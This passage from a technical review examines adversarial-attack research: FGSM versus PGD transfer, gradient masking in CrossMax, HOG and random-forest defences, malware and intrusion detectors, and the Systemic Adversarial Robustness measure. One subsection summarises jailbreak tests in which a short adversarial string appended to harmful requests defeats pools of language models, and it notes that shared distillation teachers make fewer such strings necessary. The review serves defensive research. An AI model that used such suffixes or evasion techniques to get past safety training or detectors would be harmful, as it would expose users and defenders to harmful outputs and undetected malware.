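The score for "car" depends only on the second layer. The score for "cat" rises when the first layer's value for "cat" rises or when the second layer's value for it falls. The second layer currently has the highest value for "cat", and CrossMax subtracts that value from the others.

Now suppose an attacker follows the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of "dog". Raising the second layer's score for "dog" from 2.5 to 2.6 changes the final scores from (0, −1.5, −1) to (0, −1.6, −0.9). The probability of "dog" falls from 62.9% to 62.2%, so the loss rises. The gradient therefore pushes the second layer to become more confident in the correct class. This helps for a very small step, but it works against the attacker's real goal, which is to make one more layer switch to a wrong class.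 The gradient also pushes the first layer towards "cat", while the third already favours "car".

A mean counts every layer's score with the same sign, so lowering any layer's score for "dog" or raising any layer's score for "car" raises the loss. The attacker can therefore make progress on all the layers together, including those that do not yet affect the CrossMax result. Once enough layers favour the same wrong class, CrossMax chooses it too.

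The mean is a bad rule for making the final decision, because one fooled layer can dominate it, but it can still be a good guide for the attack. In the example, the mean already gives "car" while the real defence gives "dog", so the attacker has to continue after the mean's answer changes and check success on the real defence. The attack only needs the simplified model to provide directions that eventually change the defence's answer, even if the two make different predictions.

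### The error in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but those figures were wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains that the code allowed perturbations well beyond the stated budget. The attack ran up to 20 rounds of PGD. Each round kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image it started from, but every round after the first started from the previous round's attacked image instead of the original.

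A pixel with brightness 100 could therefore reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, which can obscure the original picture. The error also made extra rounds look more effective than they were, since each one enlarged the budget. Measuring the distance between the finished image and the original would have revealed the error.

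Fort found the problem before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, and the researchers acknowledged it within days. Their corrected version, from February 2025, gives the figures of 11% and 14%. These restore some of the defence's credibility, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues has 0% robust accuracy at the same budget. Reaching 11% against an attack this strong, without adversarial training, is a real, if modest, achievement. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also accept that attacks on the defence produce patterns resembling the target class, and describe this as perhaps more convincing evidence than its benchmark scores.

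Fort reports a higher accuracy, more than 20% on CIFAR-100, for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of ResNet-152. He measured this under his own adaptive attacks, with the budget enforced, and calls the result preliminary. The higher accuracy may reflect a better model or a weaker attack, and we can't tell which without a common test of both models. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of the 46% originally reported for one self-ensemble.

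He also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Counting such images as errors would make the defence look less robust than it is, because the perturbation has arguably changed what the picture shows. But two selected images cannot show how often this happens, and a short list of answers makes agreement more likely. CIFAR images are so small that people may find some of them ambiguous even before an attack. A fair test would show people a random sample of clean and attacked images and let them say what they see without a list.

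### When an attack fails because the search is hard

A failed single-step attack is very weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because it tests only one point at the edge of the allowed region. If noise or an unusual combination rule has corrupted the gradient, that point is little better than a random one. Taking more steps helps if the gradient errors are random, but can repeat the same mistake if they are systematic.

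Masking can also come from ordinary numerical rounding, which may also explain E-SMAD's results. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, found networks so confident that their computed gradients rounded to exactly zero. Neither averaging nor extra steps helps in this case, but changing the loss function solved the problem. The study also found that a form of PGD did not become steadily more successful as ε increased. This is a warning sign, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a perfect search could never do worse with it.

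Errors in evaluation code exaggerated the attack in this case, but they can exaggerate robustness just as easily. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the evaluation of a defence accepted at this leading security conference. Changing one line of code reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

Simpler ways of combining layers also need attacks designed for them. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a defence that tries to detect attacked images, then classifies them by a vote among middle layers. It ignores the last few layers, where the wrong class usually appears. The researchers choose the voting layers that are most accurate on adversarial examples. This choice suits attacks on the final output, but an attacker who knows about the vote can instead target the chosen layers, using the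 average of their losses as a smooth substitute for the vote, and can add a term to avoid detection.

So a gap between FGSM and PGD measured on a defence that masks its gradients may have little to do with how well either perturbation transfers. PGD may do better because it samples more noise, or worse because it follows a misleading gradient over many steps. A cleaner comparison would compute both attacks on a version of the model with averaged gradients and a mean over the layers, give both the same number of gradient computations, and then test the resulting images on the real defence.

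## Hand-designed features and decision-tree ensembles

A defender can use hand-designed features, such as edge histograms or file statistics, or replace the network with decision trees. FGSM did more damage than PGD to these models in two studies from 2026, and about as much in two others.

### Edge histograms

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes an image by the directions of its edges. The gradient here is a change in brightness between nearby pixels, not the gradient of a model's loss. At each pixel, the method measures the brightness difference gₓ between the left and right neighbours and the difference g_y between the upper and lower neighbours. The edge's strength is then m = √(gₓ² + g_y²), and its direction is θ = arctan(g_y/gₓ).

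The method then divides the image into square cells and the possible directions into a few bins. For cell c and bin b, it computes

H(c, b) = sum of m over the pixels in c whose direction θ falls in b

Finally, it groups neighbouring cells into blocks and divides each block's numbers by their Euclidean length, so that a dim and a bright photograph of the same object give similar results. With cells of 8 × 8 pixels, six bins and one cell per block, it reduces a 64 × 64 colour image from 12,288 numbers to 384.

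The fine noise that fools a neural network can still distort this coarse summary, especially where the image is smooth. If brightness jumps by 100 levels at an edge, a perturbation of 4 levels per pixel can change the jump by at most 8. In a patch of clear sky, the same perturbation can create a difference of 8 where there was none. Edge strengths are never negative, so false edges in the same bin add up instead of cancelling. If each block is a single cell, the final division also magnifies these false edges until they count as much as a real outline.

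### Random forests

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, each between one feature and a threshold. A random forest, as Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined it, lets many such trees vote. Breiman made the trees differ by training each on a random sample of the data and letting each comparison use only a small random group of features. He proved that the forest's error is at most

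ρ(1 − s²)/s²

The strength s is the average margin of votes for the correct class over the most popular wrong class, and ρ measures the correlation between the trees' errors. With s = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 11%. If an attack lowered s to 0.5 and raised ρ to 0.3, the limit would be 90%. Trees that fail independently on ordinary data may therefore offer little protection against an attack that affects many of them at once.

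Trees also have no useful gradient. If a tree splits on whether a program imports more than 20 functions, going from 12 to 13 changes nothing, while going from 20 to 21 may change the output. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, combined neural networks with forests for this reason. They reported that the hybrid completely stopped white-box attacks and that fewer attacks transferred to it. But an attacker can still use another model to compute a perturbation that pushes a feature across a threshold.

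In an earlier study, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a decision tree was the most vulnerable model tested, misclassifying 47% to 89% of adversarial examples, depending on the model used to make them. A vote among different kinds of model still misclassified up to 44%.

### FGSM and PGD against HOG classifiers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether HOG features block attacks computed on a neural network. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 pixels and attacked a VGG16 network with FGSM and with PGD, which took ten steps of 2/255 from a random start. They then extracted HOG features from the attacked images and gave these features to five classifiers.

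The nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the three most similar training images. The other classical methods were a decision tree and two support vector machines (SVMs), a linear one that separates classes with flat boundaries and a kernel one that uses curved boundaries. The fifth classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows accuracy with the basic HOG settings.

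| Classifier | Clean | FGSM, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ε = 4/255 | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| Kernel SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Small neural network | 48.5% | 28.0% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 28.8% |

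FGSM did more damage than PGD in all eight configurations of HOG settings and budget, across all 32 pairings with a classical classifier and all eight with the small network. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features specific to VGG16, which HOG discards, while FGSM directly damages the low-level edges that HOG records.

Their own comparison with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, casts doubt on the role of HOG in this explanation. AlexNet works directly from pixels, but FGSM transferred better there too, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 77%, while PGD lowered it to about 83%. The drop from PGD was therefore about 54% as large as the drop from FGSM, compared with 55% to 82% for the HOG classifiers in the table. PGD was at no greater disadvantage with HOG, so its weaker transfer probably has a more general cause, such as a close fit to VGG16 or a shorter perturbation.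 The study does not report the perturbations' lengths.

Larger blocks made most of the classifiers more robust. When each block covered 3 × 3 cells instead of one, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4/255 rose from 27.4% to 36.1% for the linear SVM and from 31.0% to 59.8% for the kernel SVM. Hsain and colleagues attribute this to averaging over a larger area. Another likely reason is that real edges elsewhere in a large block keep the division from magnifying false edges in a flat cell. The decision tree did not become more robust, although its clean accuracy rose by 6 points.

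### Testing on the training images

Hsain and colleagues trained the classifiers on clean images and then tested them on attacked versions of the same images. A classifier that has memorised its training images therefore starts with an unrealistically high score. The kernel SVM had 74.3% accuracy on clean training images but 33.4% in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training. The corresponding figures for the nearest-neighbour classifier were 54.3% and 26.9%. On clean training images, this classifier starts with one correct vote out of three because each image is its own nearest neighbour.

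Much of the measured drop in accuracy may therefore be the loss of memorised answers. Even under PGD at ε = 4/255, the kernel SVM classified 43.2% of its training images correctly, a higher accuracy than it achieved on unseen clean images.

The linear SVM provides the most reliable evidence because it hardly memorised its training images. Its accuracy was 42.0% on those images and 41.3% in cross-validation. FGSM lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points and PGD by 9.5, so memorisation cannot explain why FGSM lowered it more.

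The 40 pairings are also much less independent than they seem. All the attacks came from one VGG16 network, and 35 of the pairings used the same two sets of attacked images, one for each attack. Another source network might change the results in all of them. Hsain and colleagues did not repeat their runs, and training the small network twice on identical features gave clean accuracies of 48.5% and 42.0%. This variation affects comparisons between classifiers more than comparisons between attacks, because both attacks were tested on the same trained classifier.

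The study also lacks a test with random noise of the same size. HOG responds to local contrast, so noise unrelated to VGG16 might also lower accuracy considerably. Without this test, we cannot tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the direction of the perturbation.

Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and attacked images at ε = 8/255, which does not fit that budget. A perturbation within 8/255 should usually give a similarity above 0.98. To reach 0.83, a perturbation at right angles to the image vector would have to be about two-thirds as long as that vector. They may have computed the similarity on something other than raw pixels, or the perturbations may have been larger than stated.

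### A forest trained to detect malware

The random forest that Alevcan and colleagues attacked classifies program files using 30 numeric features, including byte statistics and counts of imported functions. They generated the attacks on a neural network with two hidden layers that imitates the forest. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. PGD took ten steps of ε/4. The table shows success rates against the forest on 1,195 test files for five of the eight ε budgets.

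| ε | FGSM | PGD | Length of PGD's perturbation relative to FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 79% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 78% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 78% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 77% |

FGSM outperformed PGD at every budget, peaking at 52.9% against PGD's 45.2%. Subtracting the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassifies without an attack leaves 41 points for FGSM and 32 for PGD at ε = 0.15.

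PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter than FGSM's, but results at different budgets allow a rough correction for length. The length of FGSM's perturbation is proportional to ε, so PGD's perturbation at ε = 0.10 is about as long as FGSM's at ε = 0.078. Interpolating between FGSM's results at 0.075 and 0.10 gives a success rate of 39.7% at that length, compared with 36.2% for PGD. The correction reduces FGSM's lead from 9.2 percentage points to 3.5.

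The same calculation for the six budgets from 0.02 to 0.15 reduces FGSM's average lead from 6.1 points to 2.5, so length may account for more than half of the lead. The remaining lead is small for a single run on 1,195 files, where each success rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. At ε = 0.20 the correction makes almost no difference, because FGSM's success has already levelled off.

Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits to the source network. If so, PGD should fool that network more often than FGSM does, and the forest less often. But their transfer scores imply that both attacks fooled the source network about 66% of the time at every budget. A constant rate is implausible when the budget grows twentyfold, and equal rates give PGD no advantage on the source network.

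The source model also imitated the forest poorly, classifying only 74% of test files correctly compared with the forest's 88%. Such a mismatch may weaken an iterative attack more than FGSM, so a better source might reduce or reverse FGSM's lead.

The study reports p < 0.002, but its statistical test treats the eight budgets as separate observations even though they all involve the same files and the same two models. The study's resilience index is also unreliable. A higher value should mean that the forest resisted better. At ε = 0.15, the paper gives 55.0 under FGSM and 49.8 under PGD, even though the forest was more accurate under PGD. Recomputing the index from the published formula gives about 47 for FGSM and 55 for PGD.

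The experiment changed only the numbers describing each file and did not turn them back into working programs. A real attacker could import only whole functions and would have to keep the malware working, so these success rates probably overstate the practical risk.

### Network-intrusion detectors

Two studies of network traffic found no clear advantage for FGSM. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked a neural network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a random forest. At ε = 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM and 26.9% under 40-step PGD.

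Both attacks damaged the forest far more than the network they were computed on, which kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM and 85.4% under PGD. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the forest's sharp thresholds. Two of the features, the time of each connection and its numerical identifier, may have made these thresholds especially fragile. If each kind of attack traffic was recorded at a different time, the forest could recognise it by its connection time, and a slight change to that time would put it in the wrong period. This would explain both the forest's near-perfect accuracy before the attacks and its sudden collapse under them.

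These results are not enough to rank the two attacks, because both had already reduced accuracy to about the same floor at the smallest budget. Harmless traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set, so the forest would score almost exactly this if it labelled everything harmless. However, Raj and colleagues write that the forest also failed on harmless traffic, which does not fit this explanation.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested ensembles that combined several detectors by voting, by averaging probabilities or by training another classifier on their outputs. The candidate detectors included forests, other tree-based models and neural networks. Attacks computed on a neural network altered records of malicious traffic, and an attack succeeded if the detector classified the altered traffic as normal. PGD succeeded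 against the ensembles 98% of the time and FGSM 95%.

PGD's 3-point lead is weak evidence that iteration helps, since both attacks almost always succeeded. The paper does not state the perturbation budgets, and smaller budgets might have separated the attacks more clearly. The source network was also a candidate for the ensembles. If an ensemble included it, the attack was partly white-box, which would favour PGD.

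Adversarial training reduced the success rates to 5% for PGD and 3% for FGSM. Over all eight attacks in the study, the average success rate was 56% against the ordinary detectors and 52% to 60% against the ensembles, so combining detectors gave almost no protection. It was 25% against adversarially trained detectors and 3% against an adversarially trained ensemble. (The abstract gives 41% for the ordinary detectors, which conflicts with the 56% in the text.)

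The drop from 25% to 3% exaggerates the benefit of adding an ensemble to adversarial training. The 25% is an average over all the trained detectors, but Alatawi built the ensemble from the best of them, LightGBM, which already combines many decision trees. LightGBM scored 0.95 alone and 0.98 as the basis of the larger ensemble, on an index from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and resistance to attack.

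The trained detectors may also have learned to recognise traces of these attacks. Alatawi trained them on three classes of traffic (normal, attack and adversarial), and the adversarial examples came from the same eight methods as those in the test. A separate classifier identified FGSM and PGD examples almost perfectly, so both methods left distinctive patterns. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to avoid those patterns, but Alatawi did not test this.

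### Combining hand-designed and learned features

Feature fusion joins several sets of features into one longer list and trains a classifier on all of them. An attack computed on a neural network may disturb the learned features more than the hand-designed ones, so the classifier may still predict the correct class. Measuring this benefit requires comparing single and fused features under the same attacks, both with and without adversarial training.

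In *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on photographs of the retina, which they sorted into three stages of diabetic eye disease. Their ordinary network, DarkNet-53, classified no images correctly under FGSM or DeepFool and 10% under a noise attack. After adversarial training on all three attacks, it correctly classified 92% of a mixture of clean and attacked images. The table shows their results for fusion with two types of final classifier.

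| Features | SVM | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features from DarkNet-53 | 80.9% | 90.3% |
| HOG and two kinds of texture features | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| All of these together | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Fusion clearly improved accuracy in this comparison, but the paper does not specify whether the classifiers were trained or tested on attacked images. The 80.9% for learned features alone is hard to reconcile with the ordinary network's 0% under FGSM. The test images may have been clean, in which case the table provides no evidence of robustness. Alternatively, the network or the final classifier may have been trained on attacked images, and the 99.9% would then reflect the combined effect of that training and fusion.

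The 99.9% may also be too high because Lal and colleagues expanded 1,000 photographs to 6,497 by flipping and rotating them. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could score well by recognising individual eyes. The study did not include PGD or an attack designed against the fused features.

Hsain and colleagues attribute the 99.9% mainly to adversarial training and the learned features, because HOG alone gave little protection in their tests. However, individually weak features can still help in combination if they fail on different images. Hsain and colleagues also describe a defence that combines HOG with SIFT, another hand-designed description of local image patterns. It classified 81% of cat and dog images correctly under strong FGSM attacks, compared with 70% for a VGG network. That system also processes images at several levels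 of abstraction, so the gain may not come from HOG and SIFT alone.

There is some evidence from learned features, rather than hand-designed ones, that fusion can help without adversarial training. *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combined features from a network trained to recognise objects with features from one trained to recognise places. This improved accuracy under gradient-based attacks without lowering accuracy on clean images. The gain was larger for classes that appear in more distinctive surroundings, as we would expect if the background helped identify an object whose own features the attack had damaged. An attacker who can compute gradients through both networks could try to change the object and background features together.

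## How many attacks it takes to defeat a pool of models

Researchers usually check whether combined models have different weaknesses by measuring how often attacks transfer between them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead count how many different inputs an attacker needs to defeat most of a group of models, which they call a model pool. Their measure suits an attacker who faces many separate systems and can send each a different input, whereas the members of a voting ensemble all receive the same input.

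### What pairwise transfer rates leave out

The rates at which attacks transfer to individual models do not determine how often they fool a majority of the pool. For example, attacks computed on model A might always fool A, and fool models B and C on half of the images each. If B and C are fooled on the same half, the attacker defeats all three models on 50% of images and only A on the rest, so a majority is wrong on 50%. If the halves do not overlap, the attacker defeats exactly two models on every image, so a majority is always wrong.

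A low transfer rate also gives little protection against an attacker who targets several models together, as the white-box attacks on DVERGE showed. *What's in the box?!* (2021) reports a similar result for four models trained to have separate weaknesses. Attacks computed on some or all of the four reduced the accuracy of the targeted models almost to zero, while the others stayed fairly accurate.

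### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

For a given image and a pool of M models, Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is the fewest distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool, divided by M:

SAR at coverage 1 − δ = (1/M) · min{|V| : the inputs in V together defeat at least (1 − δ)M models}

V is a set of altered versions of the image, all within the perturbation budget, and |V| is the number of inputs in it. A model counts once, even if several inputs defeat it. If no set of inputs reaches the chosen coverage, SAR is 1. A low SAR means a few inputs are enough, which suggests the models share weaknesses.

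In a pool of ten models, one input might defeat six, a second three more and a third the last. If no other inputs do better, two inputs are enough for 90% coverage, so SAR is 2/10, or 0.2. If each input defeats only one model, the attacker needs nine inputs and SAR is 0.9.

| Coverage | Shared weaknesses | Separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

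The lowest possible SAR is 1/M, so pools of different sizes are hard to compare. At full coverage, an SAR of 1 can mean either that each model needs its own attack or that at least one model resists every attack. For a voting ensemble, the important case is an SAR of 1/M at a coverage just above one half, because a single input can then fool a majority of the members.

### Finding a small set of attacks

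Finding the smallest set exactly is a version of the set-cover problem, for which no efficient general method is known. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm:

1. Compute one input that attacks all the undefeated models together.
2. If it defeats at least one of them, keep the input and remove the models it defeats.
3. If it defeats none, attack one remaining model alone, and set that model aside if this fails too.
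4. Repeat until the chosen coverage is reached or no models remain.

For images, the joint attack is PGD on the average loss of the undefeated models, with 40 steps and three random starts.

The greedy algorithm can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one input defeats models 1 to 5, another defeats 6 to 10, and a third defeats 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The first two defeat the whole pool. The greedy algorithm starts with the third because it defeats six models, but then needs both of the others to reach 90%, so it reports 0.3 instead of 0.2.

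A theorem limits this excess. Let τ be the number of models the attacker must defeat, k\* the fewest inputs that can do it and k the number that the algorithm finds. Suppose that each joint attack defeats at least a fraction α as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would. Then

k\* ≤ k ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k\*

The proof tracks the number of models still to be defeated. Since k\* inputs can finish the task, at least one of them defeats 1/k\* or more of that number. The joint attack defeats at least a fraction α as many models as that input does, so each round multiplies the number remaining by at most 1 − α/k\*. With τ = 9, k\* = 2 and α = 1, the formula gives a limit of six inputs. Counting round by round gives a tighter limit of four, because the number falls from nine to at most four, then two, one and zero.

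In practice nobody knows α. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that guaranteeing any positive value, even for a single model, would be as hard as proving whether a network has any adversarial examples. If the attack misses adversarial inputs that exist, the estimate is too high and the pool looks more diverse than it is. Gradient masking can therefore inflate SAR, just as it inflates robust accuracy.

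### Diversity and a common teacher on MNIST

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first measured SAR on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The networks in the least diverse pool differ only in their random starting weights. Those in the second pool also differ in training data and methods, and the third pool adds several convolutional designs. A model counts as defeated if the attack changes its prediction. At ε = 0.05, SAR was much higher for the most diverse pool than for the other two, and it remained highest for that pool at larger budgets.

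The comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity, because convolutional networks may also be harder to attack individually. A budget of 0.05 is small for MNIST, a fifth of what Goodfellow and colleagues used. If enough networks resist every attack on an image, the attacks cannot reach the chosen coverage and SAR is 1, even if the remaining networks share a weakness.

The second experiment tested distillation, in which student models learn from a teacher model's answers. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 teacher on MNIST and used it to label 240,000 more handwritten digits. They then further trained the 20 networks in the most diverse pool on these labels. On 1,000 test images, SAR at 85% coverage fell substantially, while the average success rate against individual models hardly changed.

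The single-model success rate did not reflect the change because it measures only whether each model has an adversarial example, not whether several models share one. If an attacker can fool all 20 networks, the success rate is 100% whether one input fools 17 of them or each network needs its own. SAR at 85% coverage is 0.05 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

The teacher may not have caused the change, because the students also trained on the same 240,000 images, whereas their original training sets had differed. If most of the teacher's labels were correct, training on the true labels would have been almost the same. A control with students trained on the true labels for these images would separate the effect of a common teacher from the effect of common data.

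These experiments used only iterative attacks. A single-step joint attack would probably need more inputs, since in Dong and colleagues' tests, attacking four source models instead of one helped FGSM much less than it helped the momentum attack.

### Language models with the same teachers

MNIST was the only image dataset in the study, but the researchers also tested language models. The attacker adds a short string to a harmful request, and a model counts as defeated if a separate classifier labels its response harmful. The table shows the average SAR for defeating every model in two pools, before and after the models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and then of Claude Opus 4.6.

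| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Eight models from five developers | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In a third pool, of ten small models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and average individual robustness by 5.3%. The decline in SAR may not come entirely from shared weaknesses, because a model that answers the harmful request without any added text counts as defeated without requiring an attack. Students that refuse less often would therefore lower SAR even if their weaknesses were unrelated.

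### Attacks that spread through a family of defences

Defences can also share weaknesses because they work towards the same goal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mainly on purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. The eight purifiers were two filters, JPEG compression and five methods that add noise to the image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Every purifier passed its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50.

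The attacker has the classifier but not the target purifier, and cannot query the complete system. The attack, PGDTransfer, therefore uses a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM, as a substitute. It takes 40 PGD steps and at each step averages the gradient over five random runs of the substitute.

The main tests used a budget of 4/255, because larger perturbations can cause errors simply by degrading the image. Against ordinary classifiers, the average success of the best of seven transfer attacks fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255.

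The table shows success rates at 4/255 against five of the eight purifiers. The first column of results is for PGD computed on the classifier alone, and the others are for PGDTransfer with two substitutes.

| Target purifier | No substitute | DDIM | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100% (white-box) |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
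| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Attacks computed through the diffusion purifier also defeated the simpler purifiers, but attacks computed through the mean filter rarely defeated the diffusion purifiers. PGDTransfer's reported average success with DDIM is 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier; the average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%.

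On average, then, each input defeated 6.36 of the eight purifiers, and 1.64 withstood it. Four or more purifiers can therefore have withstood at most 1.64/4, or 41%, of the inputs, so at least 59% of the inputs must have defeated five or more. How often a single input defeated all eight cannot be determined from the separate rates. That share could be zero and cannot exceed 58.0%, the rate for ContrastDiff.

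The shared classifier probably contributed to this result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that it cannot explain the result alone, because the attacks computed through the mean filter used the same classifier and mostly failed against the diffusion purifiers. The result may still require it, however. The experiment shows that hiding the choice of purifier gives little protection, but a private system might also use a private classifier.

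There is much less evidence of a family-wide weakness in adversarially trained classifiers. Among four of these, PGD at 4/255 transferred on an average of only 5.8% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues emphasise a normalised rate, which divides the success rate of transfer to a target by that of a white-box attack on the same target. Transfer from one transformer, Swin-B, to another, ViT-B, succeeded on 13.6% of images, while a white-box attack on ViT-B succeeded on 42.0%, giving a normalised rate of 0.32. The normalised rate can be high even when transfer succeeds on few images, because the white-box attack may also succeed on few.

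In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found much stronger transfer between adversarially trained networks at 16/255. They trained 36 convolutional and transformer designs and tested some of them with an iterative momentum attack. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under the attack.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
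| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained networks were the better sources for both kinds of target. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite for an Inception v3 network that had misleading gradients after training on single-step attacks. Awad and colleagues trained on perturbations built up over several updates, which may have left more useful gradients. Their networks were not very robust, though. The training budget was only 2/255, an eighth of the test budget, and the networks classified 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly.

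### Success rates without a baseline

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on four sets of medical images, transferring attacks only within each group. Attacks computed on one network, including FGSM and PGD, succeeded on 80.5% to 81.4% of images when tested on a different network. An attack that combined the gradients of several networks succeeded on 92.3%. These rates mean little unless the models could do the task before the attack.

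These figures may not be good evidence that the number of steps makes no difference or that one multi-source attack nearly defeats the whole pool, because the researchers used networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on medical images. The networks had learned to recognise things like dogs and cars, and had no trained output for types of skin lesion. If a success means disagreement with the medical label, most of the errors may have existed before the attack, since guessing among seven classes is wrong 86% of the time. If it means a change in the network's own prediction, the attack may only have replaced one irrelevant label with another.

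Accuracy on unaltered images would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it. Its results across perturbation sizes favour the first explanation. When ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255, transfer success against the convolutional networks increased only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size, but errors the networks made before any attack would produce the same pattern.

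The 92.3% result may also be partly white-box. The multi-source attack combined gradients from all the source networks in a group, and the targets came from the same group. Unless the attack left out the network being tested, it used that network's own gradients.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparisons in an earlier study, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained networks on medical images and measured performance without an attack. They also tested the networks after shuffling each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The perturbation budget was equivalent to about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels.

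| Images | No attack | FGSM, shuffled | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The shuffled perturbations did almost no harm, so the damage came from the direction of the attack. FGSM transferred clearly better than PGD on the retinal images and about as well on the other two sets. At more than twice this budget, PGD was stronger on the X-rays.

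Bortsova and colleagues also found that attacks can transfer better when the source and target networks were both pretrained on ImageNet. On retinal images, attacks between pretrained networks of different designs lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24. When both networks started from random weights, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.55. The effect was similar but smaller on X-rays. On lymph node tissue, where pretraining did not improve performance, pretrained networks were slightly less vulnerable to one another's attacks.

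Transfer between medical classifiers can also be weak when their designs differ. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria diagnosis from microscope images, PGD reduced the convolutional source model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.03. A transformer still classified 82% of the transferred adversarial images correctly at a larger budget of ε = 0.1.
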